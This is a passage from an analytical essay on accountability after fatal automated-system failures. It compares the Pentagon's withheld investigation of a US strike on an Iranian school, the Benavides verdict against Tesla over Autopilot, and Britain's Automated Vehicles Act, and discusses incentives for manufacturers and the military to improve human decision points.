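Official accounts have changed. In May, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said the investigation was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026). On 24 June, President Trump said of the strike, "I don't think it was us." In July, a Pentagon official called the investigation "ongoing", and more than two dozen Democratic senators demanded an unclassified version of the findings within a week (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of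 Iran school strike*, 2026).

An official quoted by KEYT blamed the delay on the need to examine failures that went back years and involved several layers. That may well be true, and it fairly describes a shared decision, but it doesn't explain why the Pentagon couldn't release an interim account, as the NTSB did about two months after the school bus incident in Austin. In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported that the findings would stay secret until after the midterm elections. The Pentagon was still withholding them weeks after the elections on 3 November.

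As of early December, the Pentagon doesn't appear to have announced any charges, disciplinary action or compensation. The best-documented consequences are the changes to Maven. These suggest that some people in the military have learned from the strike, but outsiders can't tell whether the changes address what the investigators found.

### The Benavides verdict

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot, a Level 2 system, turned on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the SUV, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

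McGee settled with the victims' side before trial. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found him 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. The verdict was the first by a federal jury over a fatal crash involving Autopilot, according to Insurance Journal (2026). The jury set compensation at about $129 million, of which Tesla's share was $42.6 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone.

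The plaintiffs argued that the car lacked three features: a block on using Autopilot on unsuitable roads, a camera to check that the driver was paying attention, and automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane. The first two concern human decision points, because they would have limited when McGee could hand over part of the driving and alerted him when he stopped watching.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed with other business groups in support of Tesla's appeal, objects that none of these features was standard in 2019. It says that McGee was pressing the accelerator and had overridden the car's safety features, and that no car of the time would have prevented the crash. It warns that braking for objects outside the lane could cause needless stops and rear-end collisions. It argues that companies will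 leave out new safety technology if they have to pay for such reckless driving.

The point about the accelerator is the strongest because it makes McGee much more to blame than a driver who merely trusted the car. The claim about industry practice is less convincing because Tesla had both a competitor's working example and a public warning before it built McGee's car. Since 2017, General Motors had sold a hands-free system that worked only on mapped motorways and used a camera to watch the driver. That same year, after an earlier fatal crash, the NTSB recommended that carmakers, including Tesla, restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for and monitor drivers better.

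Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. In July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to overturn the verdict, or at least to limit the punitive damages to three times Tesla's share of the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The limit would reduce the total from about $243 million to $170 million. The appeal still appears to be pending.

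The trial also revealed evidence that the public would not otherwise have seen. Tesla had told the plaintiffs that certain data from the crash didn't exist, but a researcher from outside the company managed to recover them. In October 2025 the judge penalized Tesla for violations that the court called "willful" and "deliberate". Secrecy is also a problem with road vehicles, but in this case a court could punish it.

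### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

With the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, Britain has tried to settle who is responsible before crashes happen. The government can authorize a car as self-driving only if it can drive safely and legally without a person monitoring it. For each authorized car, a company called the authorised self-driving entity must answer for how it drives. If no one on board could take over, a licensed operator also has duties.

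The person in the driving seat is called the user-in-charge. While the system is driving, this person can't be prosecuted for how the car drives, for example if it speeds or runs a red light. They must still insure the car and wear a seat belt. If the car signals them to take over, it must give them reasonable time to do so, and their protection ends when that time runs out.

Regulators can fine the company, order it to fix a problem or withdraw its authorization. Giving regulators false safety information is a crime, and senior managers can be personally liable. The Act also provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to prevent future harm rather than to assign blame. An earlier law, from 2018, requires the insurer to pay victims first and lets it recover the money from whoever was at fault, so an injured cyclist needn't prove a defect in the software.

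The Act removes the moral crumple zone for people who use authorized cars, but it wouldn't have protected Vasquez or McGee. Vasquez was testing an unfinished system and McGee was using one that required supervision, so both would still have counted as drivers. A company can therefore avoid the new duties by building a very capable system and requiring the driver to watch it. The Act makes this somewhat harder by restricting marketing that could lead people to think an unauthorized car drives itself.

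Much of the scheme isn't running yet, so nobody knows how regulators will behave when an authorized car kills someone. The government has said it aims to complete the scheme in the second half of 2027.

A remote assistant who wrongly told a Waymo car in Austin that a school bus had no active signals was answering a question the company had written, using images the company had selected. Employers usually have to pay for harm their staff cause at work, which gives the company a reason to write better questions. Prosecutors could still charge the individual rather than the company, as they did in Tempe.

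### Who has a reason to improve the decision point

The table compares what usually follows a deadly mistake by the American military abroad and a fatal crash on an American road.

| | Mistaken strike | Car crash |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The state, if it chooses to | Drivers, companies and their insurers |
| Who investigates | Usually the armed forces | Police, regulators and sometimes the NTSB |
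| What the public learns | What the government releases or officials leak | Investigation reports, recall notices and trial evidence |
| Who can force a change | Commanders, the Pentagon and Congress | Regulators, and courts indirectly through damages |

Drivers can put down their phones, but they can't add a camera to the car or change when an alarm sounds. If drivers bear all the cost of a crash, the manufacturer has little financial reason to make those changes. At a hypothetical $50 per car for a camera and its software, the $243 million verdict against Tesla would pay for them in almost 4.9 million cars. Tesla's share of the compensation alone would pay for them in about 850,000.

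Damages are a slow and uneven way to get better designs. More than seven years after the Key Largo crash, Tesla is still appealing. Many victims settle, often in secret, and others can't sue together. In October 2026 a federal appeals court broke up a class action over Tesla's claims about self-driving for lack of proof that all the buyers had seen the same statement, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes*. Fear of damages can also encourage companies to hide what happened.

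Recalls and public investigations partly make up for this. In December 2023, long before the Benavides jury met, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States to strengthen Autopilot's checks on driver attention. NTSB investigators have no damages to win, and American law keeps the board's conclusions out of civil trials, so they have less reason to favour either side. They can clear the software as well as criticize it. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reported their finding that the driver in a fatal Texas crash had fully pressed the accelerator, overriding Autopilot.

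Armed forces have their own reasons to avoid mistakes. Hitting a school by mistake wastes a missile meant for a military target, the deaths can turn allies against a war, and most officers don't want to kill children. The military also changed Maven within months, much faster than the courts have dealt with Tesla. But a supplier that faces no financial penalty for a confusing display mainly risks losing its next contract, and the customer who awards that contract may also want to keep the mistake quiet.

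Officials may even be punished for assessing strikes candidly. According to the CNN account in Egypt Independent, the Defense Intelligence Agency reviewed the results of American attacks on Iranian nuclear sites without being expressly asked, because it assumed that this was its job. The analysis contradicted the president's description of the damage, a source said, and the agency's director later lost his post. If he was dismissed because of the analysis, other officials have good reason not to assess strikes until they are asked.

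The military can't simply copy the road system, because enemies would learn from a full public account of how a targeting system works, and Iranian families have little prospect of winning damages in an American court. The US Air Force's approach to its own aircraft accidents is a useful precedent. One board investigates for safety and keeps witnesses' statements confidential, while a second can produce a public report. The Pentagon could investigate mistaken strikes in the same way, with the second board outside the command that carried out the attack.

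Such boards would need good records. The Cove's article proposes that after each strike based on AI advice, units record the model, its stated confidence, any warnings about its data and the evidence people used to check it. Investigators could then tell whether an officer ignored a clear warning or never received it.

Even without lawsuits, compensation for a mistaken strike could come partly from the budget of the office that runs the targeting software. That office would then have a financial reason to fix a broken link between databases before it led to someone's death. It would also have a reason to deny that its software was involved, so someone else would have to determine whether it was.
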